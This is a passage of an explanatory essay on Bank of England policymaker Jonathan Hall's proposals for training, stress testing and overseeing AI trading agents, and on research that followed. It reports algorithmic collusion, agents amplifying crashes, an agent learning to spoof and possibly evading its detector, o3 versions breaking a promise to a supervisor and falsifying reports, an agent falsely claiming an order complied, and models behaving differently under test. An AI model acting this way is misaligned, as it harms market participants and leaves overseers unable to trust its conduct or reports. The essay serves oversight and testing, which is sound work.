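# Jonathan Hall's proposals for training, testing and overseeing AI trading agents

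## Hall's warning about AI traders and the remedies he offered

Jonathan Hall, a former trader and investment banker, is an external member of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England committee that identifies risks to the stability of the UK financial system and acts to reduce them. His speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), given at the University of Exeter Business School on 7 May 2024, described two ways AI systems might damage markets if they came to choose and carry out trades themselves. It also suggested how firms and regulators could prevent this damage.

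Hall was speaking for himself and not on behalf of the FPC, the Bank or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets. He called the analysis an extended thought experiment about future systems and said he saw none of these risks in the market at the time. He cited a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM of firms that trade with their own money. Machine learning was already common at those firms, but mostly as linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than neural networks. The inputs included the size and balance of the order book, recent trends and volatility. Most of the firms thought more advanced methods might be promising later.

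The FPC was set up in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, and Hall described its enemy as amplification, meaning behaviour that makes a market shock larger instead of absorbing it. Before he turned to AI, he had worked on this problem in *With Leverage Comes Responsibility* (Hall, 2023), using the example of investment funds that had borrowed heavily on behalf of pension schemes and amplified a shock in autumn 2022. In his Exeter speech, Hall asked whether AI traders could become another source of amplification.

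### Networks, rewards and trading agents

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of connected units. Each connection has a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on some measure. A network with more than three layers is usually called deep. Hall's example was GPT-3, a language model with 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. A network's output can be text, a label for a picture, or an order to buy or sell that goes straight to the market.

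In supervised learning, a network learns from data to predict known values. In reinforcement learning, it learns by acting in an environment, and what it learns depends on the reward function, the measure the network is trained to maximise, such as trading profit. Hall uses "deep trading agent" to mean a deep neural network that chooses and executes trading strategies itself. A firm could instead use deep learning only to look for trading signals and feed them into a simpler, more predictable algorithm. Hall understood that some firms already did this, and thought it might be less dangerous.

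Hall distinguished two kinds of error. One is model failure, where the model does not do what its makers asked. In a 2014 experiment, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, but a neural network then classified the animal as a gibbon with very high confidence. Hall wondered whether a tiny change in prices could similarly flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". An observer would find it very hard to tell such a mistake from a response to a real but obscure pattern in the prices.

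The other kind is misspecification, where the model does what its makers asked but they gave it the wrong goal. Hall's illustration was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and uses up the world's resources to do it. In markets, a trader's goal is profit, while the public wants a stable and efficient market. These goals are usually compatible, but a system that pursues profit very hard may find situations where they conflict.

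### Val, the value trader

Hall sorted traders into two types, though he acknowledged that real traders mix the two. A value trader looks for information about economic fundamentals that prices do not yet reflect. By buying cheap assets and selling expensive ones, this trader pushes prices towards fair value. A flow-analysis trader works out who is about to buy or sell. If an asset is already cheap but more selling is coming, the flow-analysis trader sells too, which pushes the price further from fair value. Hall then imagined a neural network doing each job.

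Hall named the value trader "Val". Its developers would first train it on past prices and all the readable data about fundamentals, until it became in effect a simulation of the market. To make it trade, they would have to add profit and loss, risk measures, and limits at which Val must close a position. Managers could then adjust it with human feedback. Val would present two alternatives, a person would choose the better one, and over many rounds its reward function would move towards human preferences. Hall pointed out that developers use this method because they find the reward function hard to write down, but that they still do not know exactly what it is when they finish.

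If Val works and markets stay calm for a long time, it will make more money than human value traders because it takes in more data and adjusts prices faster. Investors will then move their capital to Val, and the human value traders will leave the market. Hall had seen this happen in fast trading. Early in his career, he would set up several possible trades before the release of US employment figures, then rush to execute the one that fitted the news. He said no sensible person now expects to make money regularly that way.

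Prices in Val's market should be more accurate, but Hall worried that the market would also be more brittle. He drew on the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz, who measures the health of a system by its resilience as well as its efficiency. Resilience depends on reserves and redundancy, which look wasteful until something goes wrong, and natural ecosystems tend to settle where efficiency and resilience are in balance. Hall (2025) still used this idea in *Financial Stability And Growth*, which explained the FPC's whole mandate as a balance between the two.

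Hall doubted that machines could make markets more efficient without making them less resilient, for two reasons. First, deep networks still made errors like the panda one and seemed, if anything, more brittle than people. Second, as more capital follows a single strategy, each trade earns less profit, so traders borrow more to keep up their returns, and a smaller surprise is then enough to hurt them.

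In the mid-1990s, the success of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders, set off a rush to hire mathematicians as traders. Hall was a physicist with no experience of finance, and he thinks the rush is probably why he got his job. The prevailing view was that markets offered free money to anyone clever enough, and that a trader with a losing position should double it. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the Russian one of 1998 ended that confidence. LTCM almost collapsed, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had to coordinate a rescue. The fund's risk calculations had left out earlier periods of high volatility such as 1987. Val's training data could have a similar gap, and its managers would find the gap hard to detect because Val's internal workings are hidden.

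LTCM is good evidence that crowding and borrowing can destabilise a market full of very clever traders, but weaker evidence about AI, since those traders were human. For AI to make things worse, the machines would have to resemble one another more than the people they replace do. Hall said his intuition was that they would, because once the industry agrees on the best design and its models can take in all the readable data, nobody has a financial reason to pay for a different one. Human traders vary partly because each can absorb only so much information, and this variety helps the market cope with surprises. He accepted that models with different data, settings and time horizons could instead form a market as diverse as today's. He also thought it quite possible that AI would make markets more diverse at first and less so later, which would make the risk harder for regulators to spot because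 the early figures would look reassuring.

### Flo, the flow-analysis trader

"Flo" would make its money by predicting other traders. People already do a lot of this by studying auctions, month-end rebalancing by large funds, and the price moves that will make a trend-following fund change its position. High-frequency trading programs also do it over very short periods, and some submit small orders to see the response. Unlike most of those programs, Flo would rely on deep learning, and it would learn by reinforcement in a market where other agents were acting and learning at the same time.

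One danger is that AI traders can collude without any agreement or bad intent. When the same players meet repeatedly, each often does best by cooperating until another stops. An agent whose rivals have similar incentives can arrive at this strategy by maximising profit. Hall cited simulations by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which AI speculators in some conditions earned almost as much as a full cartel would. In those conditions, prices also became less informative, and liquidity, the ease with which others can trade, fell.

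The other danger is that Flo could amplify market shocks. A sudden shift in supply and demand hurts Val, but Flo could learn to profit from it, which would give Flo a reason to make such shifts larger or more frequent. At the extreme, Flo might learn that an unstable market is the most profitable. Hall was particularly concerned that this tendency could stay hidden on ordinary days and appear only when a shock hit.

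In 2024, simulations supported the argument about collusion, while the argument about deliberate amplification rested on Hall's reasoning about incentives. That reasoning holds only if Flo's trades are large enough to move prices or trigger selling by others. Hall also conceded that human traders already have the same incentive and that the FCA deals with it through its market abuse rules. With Flo, however, the result could occur without anyone at the firm intending it.

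### Limits, rules and a manager

Hall ended with three areas of focus, the first of which was training, monitoring and control. He said firms should train deep trading agents extensively and test them in what he called multi-agent sandboxes, which are simulated markets where several trading agents act and learn together. Each agent should have tight risk limits, including stop-loss limits, which are preset losses at which it must close a position. Managers should watch for erratic behaviour and be able to shut the system down. The FPC should monitor the new traders' effect on the market as a whole.

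To align AI trading agents with regulations, Hall wanted firms to train them to follow the conduct and market-abuse rules that regulators and trading venues impose on traders. He mentioned one possible method, the "constitution" of written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses in training. Firms would have to update the training whenever they found an agent departing from what regulators intended. They would also have to keep reinforcing the rules, because a neural network can lose what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Finally, they would need to check that an agent had learned to value compliance itself, not just to avoid getting caught.

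The third area was stress testing, which Hall wanted to do more than measure losses. He wanted testers to look deliberately for awkward scenarios, since a network may react smoothly to nine price moves and wildly to the tenth. They should also use the tests to learn an agent's reaction function (how it responds to each state of the market) and to search for any hidden tendency to amplify shocks. They should repeat the tests because the agent may forget what it learned or change under the influence of other agents.

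Under all three remedies, an AI trader should be subject to limits and rules and answer to a manager, as a human trader does. A head of trading cannot see inside a trader's brain but can learn how that trader tends to behave when prices fall, and Hall thought people could come to know a network in much the same way. If a manager picks a complex network over a simpler model and the complexity causes harm, then in Hall's words "the buck stops with the manager", who cannot offer as an excuse that the network behaved differently from a simplified account of it.

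The comparison with human traders is imperfect because people arrive at work already afraid of dismissal or prosecution, whereas developers have to train any equivalent into a network. Hall also warned that similar stop-loss practices can make traders sell together, and he pointed to flash crashes, in which high-frequency firms created self-reinforcing waves of selling. A stop-loss limit that protects one firm may add to the fall if fifty firms set theirs at the same level. No single manager is responsible for that risk, and Hall left it to the FPC to monitor through market analysis and system-wide stress tests, but he proposed no new power for the committee to act on any problems it found.

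### From thought experiment to policy dispute

According to the Bank of England's *Speeches* feed, Hall gave another speech, "Principals and Agents", on 11 November 2026 at the CFM-Imperial Workshop on Quantitative Finance, hosted by Deutsche Bank. The next day, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Hall had warned that autonomous AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision. Collusion and amplification were also Flo's two dangers in Hall's 2024 Exeter speech. He said less about liquidity there, mainly that it suffered when the simulated traders colluded.

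By then the Bank was treating the subject as much more immediate. In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, described AI as "reshaping finance at speed". The law firm Burges Salmon quoted her prediction of AI agents "devising and executing trading strategies in financial markets", which is nearly Hall's definition of a deep trading agent. In November the FPC examined what might happen when many agents react to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

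St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, found traders who expected a slower change, believing that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms were already using AI agents. This suggests faster change, but the figure is not specific to trading, so it doesn't show how soon agents will replace traders.

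One view of what should follow is that existing duties are enough if firms apply them well. Hall came close to this view in 2024, when regulators already held managers to the conduct rules and he thought it unclear whether they needed to require anything more. Breeden has leaned towards a second view, that autonomous agents need new rules or safeguards across the whole market. Banking Exchange quoted her as saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human involvement in every action was unlikely to be realistic. The Bank was also looking at kill switches for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

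The remaining view is that AI adds little new to algorithmic trading, and much of Hall's own material could support it. LTCM nearly collapsed under human management, flash crashes arose among programs that mostly did not use deep learning, and human traders can already profit by making a shock worse. If this view is right, the controls that firms and trading venues already apply to algorithms should handle most of the risk, and the extra training and testing Hall proposes would have to justify their cost.

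## Training an AI trader to follow market rules and risk limits

Hall described the training of his imaginary value trader, Val, as a series of steps, and the developers' goal for the network becomes harder to state as training goes on. In the supervised stage, the goal is to predict values the developers already know, such as the next price, so anyone can check how accurate the network is. The developers next add stop-loss limits, which they can also write down, for example as a maximum loss of 2% on any position.

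The goal becomes unclear in the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers normally train a second network, the preference model, on people's choices between pairs of options, so that it predicts which option a person would choose. The trading network then learns to earn high scores from the preference model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Constitutional AI* that this method typically uses tens of thousands of human choices, and that nobody can understand or summarise their combined effect. The result is the unknown reward function that Hall warned about. If a manager has only compared trades from calm markets, the preference model will still score trades in a crash, and nobody will know beforehand which ones it favours.

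### Writing the rule book into the training

Hall drew on a paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic when he expressed "cautious optimism" about training Flo, his flow-analysis trader, to respect market-abuse rules. Bai and colleagues wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without having people label the harmful ones. They started with a model they had trained only to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model then criticised its own answer against a written principle and rewrote it. They repeated this several times with principles picked at random, then retrained the model on the rewritten answers.

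In the next stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on those choices and used it for reinforcement learning, much as they would have used human feedback. The "constitution" had about ten principles. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harmfulness, and it was less harmful for the same level of helpfulness.

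Hall suggested that regulators or trading venues could require Flo's constitution to include their rule book. As an invented example, suppose the agent plans to place a large buy order and cancel it once the price has risen. In the criticism step, it would check this plan against the rule on misleading orders. It would then rewrite the plan without the order, and the developers would retrain the agent on the new version.

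The method needs some adapting for trading. It requires a model to criticise its output in words, so it suits a language model better than a network that turns prices directly into orders, which is how Hall pictured Flo. This limitation matters less than it did in 2024, because language models now trade too. Wang and Saxena note in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) that the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. A constitution only partly solves the problem of the unknown reward function. People can read the principles, but the final training still maximises the score of a preference model, which may apply a rule differently from the regulator who wrote it.

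Hall doubted that regulators needed to make rule-book training compulsory, because managers are already responsible for their algorithms' conduct and, in his view, should already be using the rule book implicitly in training. But he thought a market-wide discussion of how to do this might help managers find the best practice. His argument assumes that managers can tell whether the training has worked.

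He also expected each firm to fit the rules to its own models. Bai and colleagues, who chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, had likewise thought developers should adapt them to each use. An experiment by Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, supports this. They had two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, quote buying and selling prices in a simulated market, with or without a one-sentence reminder about conduct. When no other control was in place, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions without the reminder and in 2 of 30 with it. Haiku rarely traded with itself anyway, and the reminder only reduced its ordinary business. A reminder in a prompt is much weaker than training, but its effect still depended on the model.

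### Why the training has to be repeated

Markets change, so a firm will want to keep training its agent on new data. Hall warned that this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning completely overwrites what a network learned before. This can happen because the network stores old and new learning in the same weights. When developers retrain it on last month's prices, they adjust the weights to reduce the error on those prices, without protecting a rule the network learned a year ago. An agent could therefore pass its compliance tests but follow the rules less reliably after a routine update.

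Adding new information to the prompt does not change the model's weights, but Hall noted that some prompts can override earlier learning much as a weight update can. He thought current networks were worse than people at taking in new information without losing the old. He gave no example of a trading agent that had forgotten the rules, so his case for reinforcing them rests on how neural networks behave in general. Rerunning the compliance tests after every update would be an easy precaution.

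Training also has to change when an agent's behaviour departs from what regulators intended, even if it fits the wording of a rule. This could happen under the US law on spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can trade against them, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) observed that official US guidance does not count reckless conduct as spoofing. A trading agent that learned to spoof by accident might therefore not break the rule, although it would harm other traders just as much. A firm that trained its agent only on the text of the rule could miss this behaviour.

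### Following the rules or avoiding detection

Hall wanted AI traders to value compliance. Tests can't easily distinguish such an agent from one that only avoids getting caught, because both behave the same way when they expect someone to be checking.

Byrd's experiment shows the difficulty. He built a spoofing program by hand, ran it in a simulated market of about a thousand traders, and trained a detector to recognise its pattern of orders. The detector scored each sequence of 20 actions from 0 to 1. He then added a simple learning agent instructed only to maximise profit. The agent learned to spoof, with an average score of 0.755.

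Next, he multiplied the agent's reward for each profitable trade by one minus the detector's score, so a $100 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as $10. The average score fell to 0.072 and the average profit from about $62,000 to $20,000. With another method, which used the detector to make suspicious actions less likely, the score fell to 0.043 and the profit was about $22,000.

Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to make good profits without spoofing. However, he used the same detector to train the agent and to judge it, so the agent may instead have learned to manipulate the market in ways the detector missed. One reason to suspect this is that the traders who watch the order book, whom spoofing exploits, still lost about $84,000 on average under the more successful method. They lost less than $2,000 when the agent could not cancel orders and so could not spoof. Byrd acknowledged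 that his method can only discourage behaviour that the detector recognises.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two explanations in language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. The first copy's documents said that the automated grader which scores the model in training rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The second copy's documents said the reverse. The first copy should be more honest than the second if the model follows its developers, and less honest if it follows the grader. The researchers avoided putting this information in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested.

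Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The researchers tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. A test that involved falsifying reports gave a similar pattern.

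These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the tasks had nothing to do with markets, so we cannot infer from the figures how often a trading agent would behave this way. But they show that reinforcement learning can produce the behaviour Hall was worried about. Hall advises retraining an agent whenever it departs from what regulators intended, but Højmark and colleagues argue that such retraining may only teach a model what its grader checks in that situation, without changing its underlying aim. A trading firm could adapt their method by training two copies of its agent to expect different kinds of surveillance and then comparing the copies' orders.

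Agents also break rules without hiding it. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models $100,000 of imaginary money and stated the trading rules in the prompt. A separate program checked every order and rejected those that broke a rule. Averaged across the test conditions, 8.0% of the orders from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke a market rule, compared with 11.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable and 11.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Astra's figure is lower partly because it placed no orders in about 42% of sessions.

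All three models had more orders rejected when told to seek maximum profit than when told to seek good returns within the rules. Telling them to make a profit while avoiding detection had no consistent effect. In one earlier trial, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a share had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% daily limit, and tried to sell it at that price anyway. In its explanation, it wrote that the order complied with every rule.

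Explanations like this can mislead a checker. Luo and colleagues asked other models to judge 128 orders that the program had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly approved 6% of them when it saw only the rules, the account and the order, but 15% when it also saw the trader's explanation. Telling it to check each rule cut this to under 2%. A firm testing its agent should therefore start from the orders and treat the agent's explanations of them with caution.

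### Limits inside and outside the model

Training cannot guarantee compliance, so it matters where a firm puts its risk limits. Hall wanted stop-loss limits inside the algorithm, and human oversight and a kill switch outside it. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic trading agents built on language models and found that none enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. In one, the stop-loss was only a number the model wrote in its own report. The QuantAgent paper described a stop-loss that was missing from that agent's code. All seven were research prototypes that could not send orders to a market, so anyone who connected one to a brokerage account would have to add these controls.

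Hygentra AI, a company that sells trading agents, did not train its model to follow the rules. The model chose each trade and its stop, and a separate program closed the position. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,627 completed trades by four of the company's agents, mostly simulated trades at live cryptocurrency prices. It reports that 97.5% of gross losses stayed within the stops that the agents had declared. A single setting removed this protection from 13 to 25 August 2026. The evidence is weak because the company was studying its own product, but it suggests that an agent can keep to its limits without having learned to follow them.

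The same caution applies to any control that blocks bad orders. Nandi and colleagues also tested a filter that rejected every order that would have made an agent trade with itself, which necessarily cut such trades to zero for both models. A manager who looked only at the trading record might credit the agent with good behaviour that came entirely from the filter.

### How stop-losses can deepen a fall

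A stop-loss limits one firm's loss by selling, but the sale pushes the price down for everyone else. In a hypothetical market, ten agents hold equal positions, and each forced sale cuts the price by 1 point. A shock then lowers the price by 2 points. If every agent's stop is set at a fall of 2 points, all ten sell and the total fall reaches 12. If the stops are at 2, 4, 6 and so on, only the first agent sells, and the fall ends at 3 because the next stop is at 4. But if the stops are too close together, at 2, 3, 4 and so on, each sale triggers the next and the fall again reaches 12.

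*Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (Bainier, Fyon and colleagues, 2026) puts the same idea into a mathematical model. In the model, *d* is the fall in price from its recent average, Φ(*d*) is the volume of stop-loss orders that a fall of that size triggers, and λ is the effect of each unit sold on the price. Forced selling lowers the price by λΦ(*d*). The selling starts to feed itself when the slope of λΦ(*d*) goes above 1, because a further one-point fall then triggers enough sales to lower the price by more than another point.

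The speed of a price decline also matters in their model. In a slow decline, the recent average falls with the price and few stops go off, but a sudden drop of the same size can start a cascade. Stops that a firm fixes to its purchase price would not adjust this way. The model is purely theoretical, and a regulator using it would need to know where firms across the market had set their stops.

Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which 400 agents followed trading decisions taken from three language models. When all the agents had the same 3% stop-loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. The researchers also tried a limit that stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%, without selling its shares. Agents based on a DeepSeek model turned a crash that would have been 9.2% without any agents into one of 17.3% when they had no controls, but the crash stayed at 9.2%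 with this limit. The limit worked less well after a fake news headline, when 6% of runs still crashed because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

The collapses come from an extreme case in which all traders set their stops at the same level. Real traders do not, but Hall's warning about flash crashes applies even if their stops are only similar. He feared that the self-reinforcing selling seen among high-frequency firms could spread to algorithms with much larger positions, whose forced sales would move prices further.

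A limit that halts trading is safer for the market than one that triggers a sale, but a firm may not want it because it leaves the firm holding a losing position. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each agent managed shares for an investor who could wait for the price to recover. A fund that has borrowed to trade may not be able to wait, so its manager has good reason to choose a stop-loss that sells. The manager also can't keep the fund's stops away from its rivals' stops, because firms do not normally tell one another where their stops are.

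## Testing AI traders in simulated markets before they trade

A firm usually first tests a trading strategy with a backtest, which replays past prices and calculates what the strategy would have earned. These prices do not respond to the agent's orders. Suppose a share once fell from 100 to 95 in an hour, and the agent sells a million shares during the replay of that fall. The replayed price still ends at 95. In a live market, the sale might push the price to 93, trigger other firms' stop-losses and attract traders who had spotted a large seller.

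This matters little if the agent's orders are too small to move prices. But a backtest can't detect either of the dangers Hall saw in Flo, because an agent can't collude with traders in historical data or make a past crash worse. Byrd's agent learned to spoof only because the simulated traders around it reacted to its orders.

In a simulated market, agents trade with other programs instead of being tested on recorded market data. The agents submit orders, a pricing rule turns the orders into a price, and each agent adjusts its behaviour based on what it earned. Hall cited a warning from a cybersecurity centre at Berkeley that this kind of learning could make herding worse, because agents respond rapidly to one another and amplify what the others do. Tests of one agent at a time would miss the risk that many agents together could strain markets even if each worked as intended. The FPC was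 concerned about this risk in November 2026, according to Business Quarter.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) report in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that hedge funds often train learning agents in simulated markets before letting them carry out real orders, much as developers train self-driving cars in virtual environments. Trial and error with real money would be expensive and very slow. The agents in the paper's experiments needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy, which at one round a second would take between about 230 days and 1,600 years.

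### Searching for the scenario that breaks the agent

Hall's first demand was that testers create stress scenarios with adversarial techniques, which search deliberately for inputs that make a network fail. To make their altered panda image, Goodfellow and his colleagues calculated which way to change each pixel to increase the network's error, then changed every pixel slightly in that direction. The network labelled the result a gibbon with such high confidence that, as Hall noted, it would have picked the panda over any real photograph of a gibbon.

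A tester could take an ordinary day's prices and calculate which small changes would do most to turn a trading agent's buy order into a sell order. Random testing would probably miss these changes. If an agent misbehaves in one market state out of a million, a thousand random scenarios have only about a 0.1% chance of including it. Testing the agent on past crises wouldn't help much either, because there have been too few of them.

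Developers can then retrain the agent on the failures they find, which Hall said can improve performance, though they may not have found them all. They also have to decide which failures could happen in practice. A tester can set the pixels in an image to any value, but some combinations of prices will never occur in a market because traders would immediately profit from the difference. A rival might create other combinations on purpose. To find those, developers can put a hostile agent in the simulated market, give it a realistic amount of money, and reward it for making the tested agent fail.

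### Mapping reactions and hidden incentives

Hall's second demand was that stress tests map an agent's reaction function. In a simulated market, testers can run the same day many times with price falls of 1%, 2%, 3% and so on, and record the agent's orders each time. If the agent buys after a 3% fall and sells everything after a 4% fall, they have found a threshold to investigate.

Testers can look for a hidden incentive to amplify shocks in a similar way. Wang and Saxena compared simulated crashes with and without their agents, which showed how much the agents added to the fall. Testers could also check whether an agent earns more when the fall is larger. An agent that deepens the fall and profits from it is worrying. Profit alone is not a bad sign, since a trader who buys near the bottom makes money and helps stop the fall. The test needs large shocks, because Hall expected the tendency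 to amplify shocks to stay hidden on ordinary days.

### Why testing cannot stop at launch

Hall's third demand was that testing continue after an agent starts trading. One reason is that an agent can forget what it has learned when it is retrained. The other is opponent shaping, in which one agent's actions influence how another agent learns. Hall cited 2017 work on this by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, and compared opponent shaping to the way social norms shape people's values.

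An agent might trade heavily against a rival each time the rival offers a better price. If the rival is still learning, it may stop offering better prices, even though its own developers have changed nothing. A firm's test results can therefore go out of date because another firm has introduced a new agent. The firm can rerun its tests after its own updates, but it will not usually know when a competitor has updated its agent, so it also needs to watch for changes in how its own agent trades.

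Hall also worried about emergent communication, in which agents that learn together develop signals that people generally cannot interpret. He said research on multi-agent learning suggested that collusion was one part of this wider problem. Anyone who runs a simulated market should therefore check whether the agents are communicating rather than assume that the set-up prevents it.

### When cooperation pays

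Agents can also cooperate without communicating. Hall explained this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by betraying the other if they play once, but may do better by cooperating if they play repeatedly. He cited the success of "tit for tat", a strategy of cooperating until betrayed and then responding in kind.

Suppose two traders each earn 10 per round when both cooperate. A trader who defects earns 15 in that round, but the other then stops cooperating, and both earn 6 in every later round. Let δ be the weight a trader puts on next-round profit, so that 10 in the next round is worth 10δ now.

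Cooperating forever is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which equals 10/(1 − δ).

Defecting is worth 15 + 6δ + 6δ² + …, which equals 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is rational when the first value is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, so δ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. Cooperating is worth 20 and defecting 21 at δ = 0.5, compared with 200 and 129 at δ = 0.95. An agent that trades many times a second has little reason to discount the next round, so its δ is likely to be high.

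In this example, each trader can see whether the other has defected. In many markets, traders see only prices, which can move for reasons other than a defection. Dou and colleagues wanted to know whether AI traders would learn to cooperate anyway.

### Two routes to collusive profits

In the simulated market, a new asset appears each round and its true value becomes public at the end of the round. In the main experiments, two AI speculators know this value in advance. Each earns the difference between the value and the price, multiplied by the quantity it buys. A "noise trader" places random orders, and a group of investors ignores the news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price, trying to keep it close to the asset's true value and to avoid holding a large inventory.

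If the speculators place large orders, the price moves close to the true value and little profit is left. Both would earn more if they placed smaller orders, but each is tempted to order more while the other holds back.

The speculators use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of scores, one for every order size in every state of the market. A state consists of the last round's price and value and the current value. With 31 price levels, 10 values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 scores. After each round, the agent updates the score of the order it has just placed:

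new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next state)

The 0.95 serves the same purpose as δ. At first, the agent tries many orders at random, but it increasingly picks the one with the highest score. Neither agent is told that it has a rival.

Dou and colleagues measured collusion among AI speculators on a scale where 0 is the profit of competing traders and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel. With little noise trading, the average over 1,000 runs was about 0.75. Even a perfect cartel would have earned only about 13% more than competing traders in this market, so the AI speculators earned about 10% more.

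The two speculators colluded by using a price-trigger strategy, in which both hold back until the price moves too far and then trade aggressively for a round or two. The researchers showed this by adding unexpected orders to the market. When the extra orders equalled 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the speculators did not react. At 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both traded more aggressively in the next round, by a similar amount each time. Hall wanted testers to find this kind of uneven reaction function. When the researchers hid the last price from the agents, the collusion disappeared.

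With a lot of noise trading, prices reveal too little about the other speculator for this strategy to work, but the agents still earned more than competing traders would. A large order sometimes coincides by chance with random orders in the same direction and makes a heavy loss. The agent then gives that order a very low score and stops using it, so the score is never corrected. A lucky profit has a less lasting effect, because the agent keeps using the order until its score falls back to a realistic level. Both agents therefore become too cautious, which keeps profits high. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". When they forced one agent to place a larger order, the other lost money but did not respond.

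The repeated-game calculation applies only to the price-trigger strategy. When the researchers raised the weight on future profit from 0.05 to 0.95, collusion increased in the low-noise market but hardly changed in the high-noise one. Adding speculators, up to nine, eventually reduced collusion in both markets.

However the agents came to collude, more collusion meant lower liquidity, larger pricing errors and less informative prices. Prices were less informative because the speculators held back orders that would have revealed what they knew. In the low-noise market, each speculator earned about 54 per round on average, almost all of it from the investors who ignored the news. In the high-noise market, they earned the same, but about a fifth of it came from the noise trader.

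These results make it harder to choose a remedy. A regulator might try to prevent price-trigger strategies by limiting how much an agent can remember, but Dou and colleagues warn that this could worsen the over-cautious kind of collusion.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because it means having a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself denies any "agreement, communication, or intent". This is a fair legal point, and Dou and colleagues agree that existing competition law largely fails to cover such behaviour. It matters less to a committee concerned with stability, because the loss of liquidity is the same whatever the behaviour is called. It does matter for testing, because testers who search only for threats and punishments will miss agents that are merely too cautious. They should also compare the agents' profits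 with what competing traders would earn, which is much easier in a simulated market because the tester knows the asset's true value.

### Do the results carry over to real markets?

Dou and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. Their agents use a small table, whereas Hall was writing about deep networks. The danger may not be smaller in practice, though, because price-trigger collusion became stronger when the agents had a longer history of prices or orders. The results also held when the agents learned at different speeds and when the market maker was a learning program.

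A more serious difference is that the two speculators learned together for at least 20 million rounds in a market whose basic conditions never changed. Rival firms would probably train their agents separately, and the agents would first meet in a live market that keeps changing. They might not have time to learn to cooperate, or they might cooperate immediately if the firms had trained them in similar simulators. We cannot tell from the experiment which is more likely.

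The study provides even less evidence about Hall's fear that Flo would amplify shocks. Each asset lasts only one round, so a crash can't build up, and Dou and colleagues leave bubbles and crashes for later work. The case that Flo would amplify shocks deliberately is therefore no stronger than it was in 2024.

A simulated market also needs realistic human traders, as long as people continue to trade. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) warns against using language models to play them, on evidence from experimental finance. There is also little live agent behaviour to compare a simulation with. According to Business Quarter, only 2% of the financial firms that fully answered an October 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA had deployed agents with broad autonomy.

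The agent may also behave differently because it is in a simulation. Breeden cited evidence that some models act differently in testing and in real life, so an agent that complies with the rules in a simulation may not comply in live trading. A firm can partly check for this by comparing the agent's live orders with those it placed in similar simulated conditions, but it can't make that comparison for a severe crash until one happens.

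### Do language models herd?

Hall suspected that AI traders would behave more alike than the people they replace. The results of the best-known experiment on language models seem inconsistent with this. In it, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic test of herding originally run with financial professionals. Each participant receives a private signal about an asset's value and sees what earlier participants did, then decides whether to trust the signal or follow the crowd.

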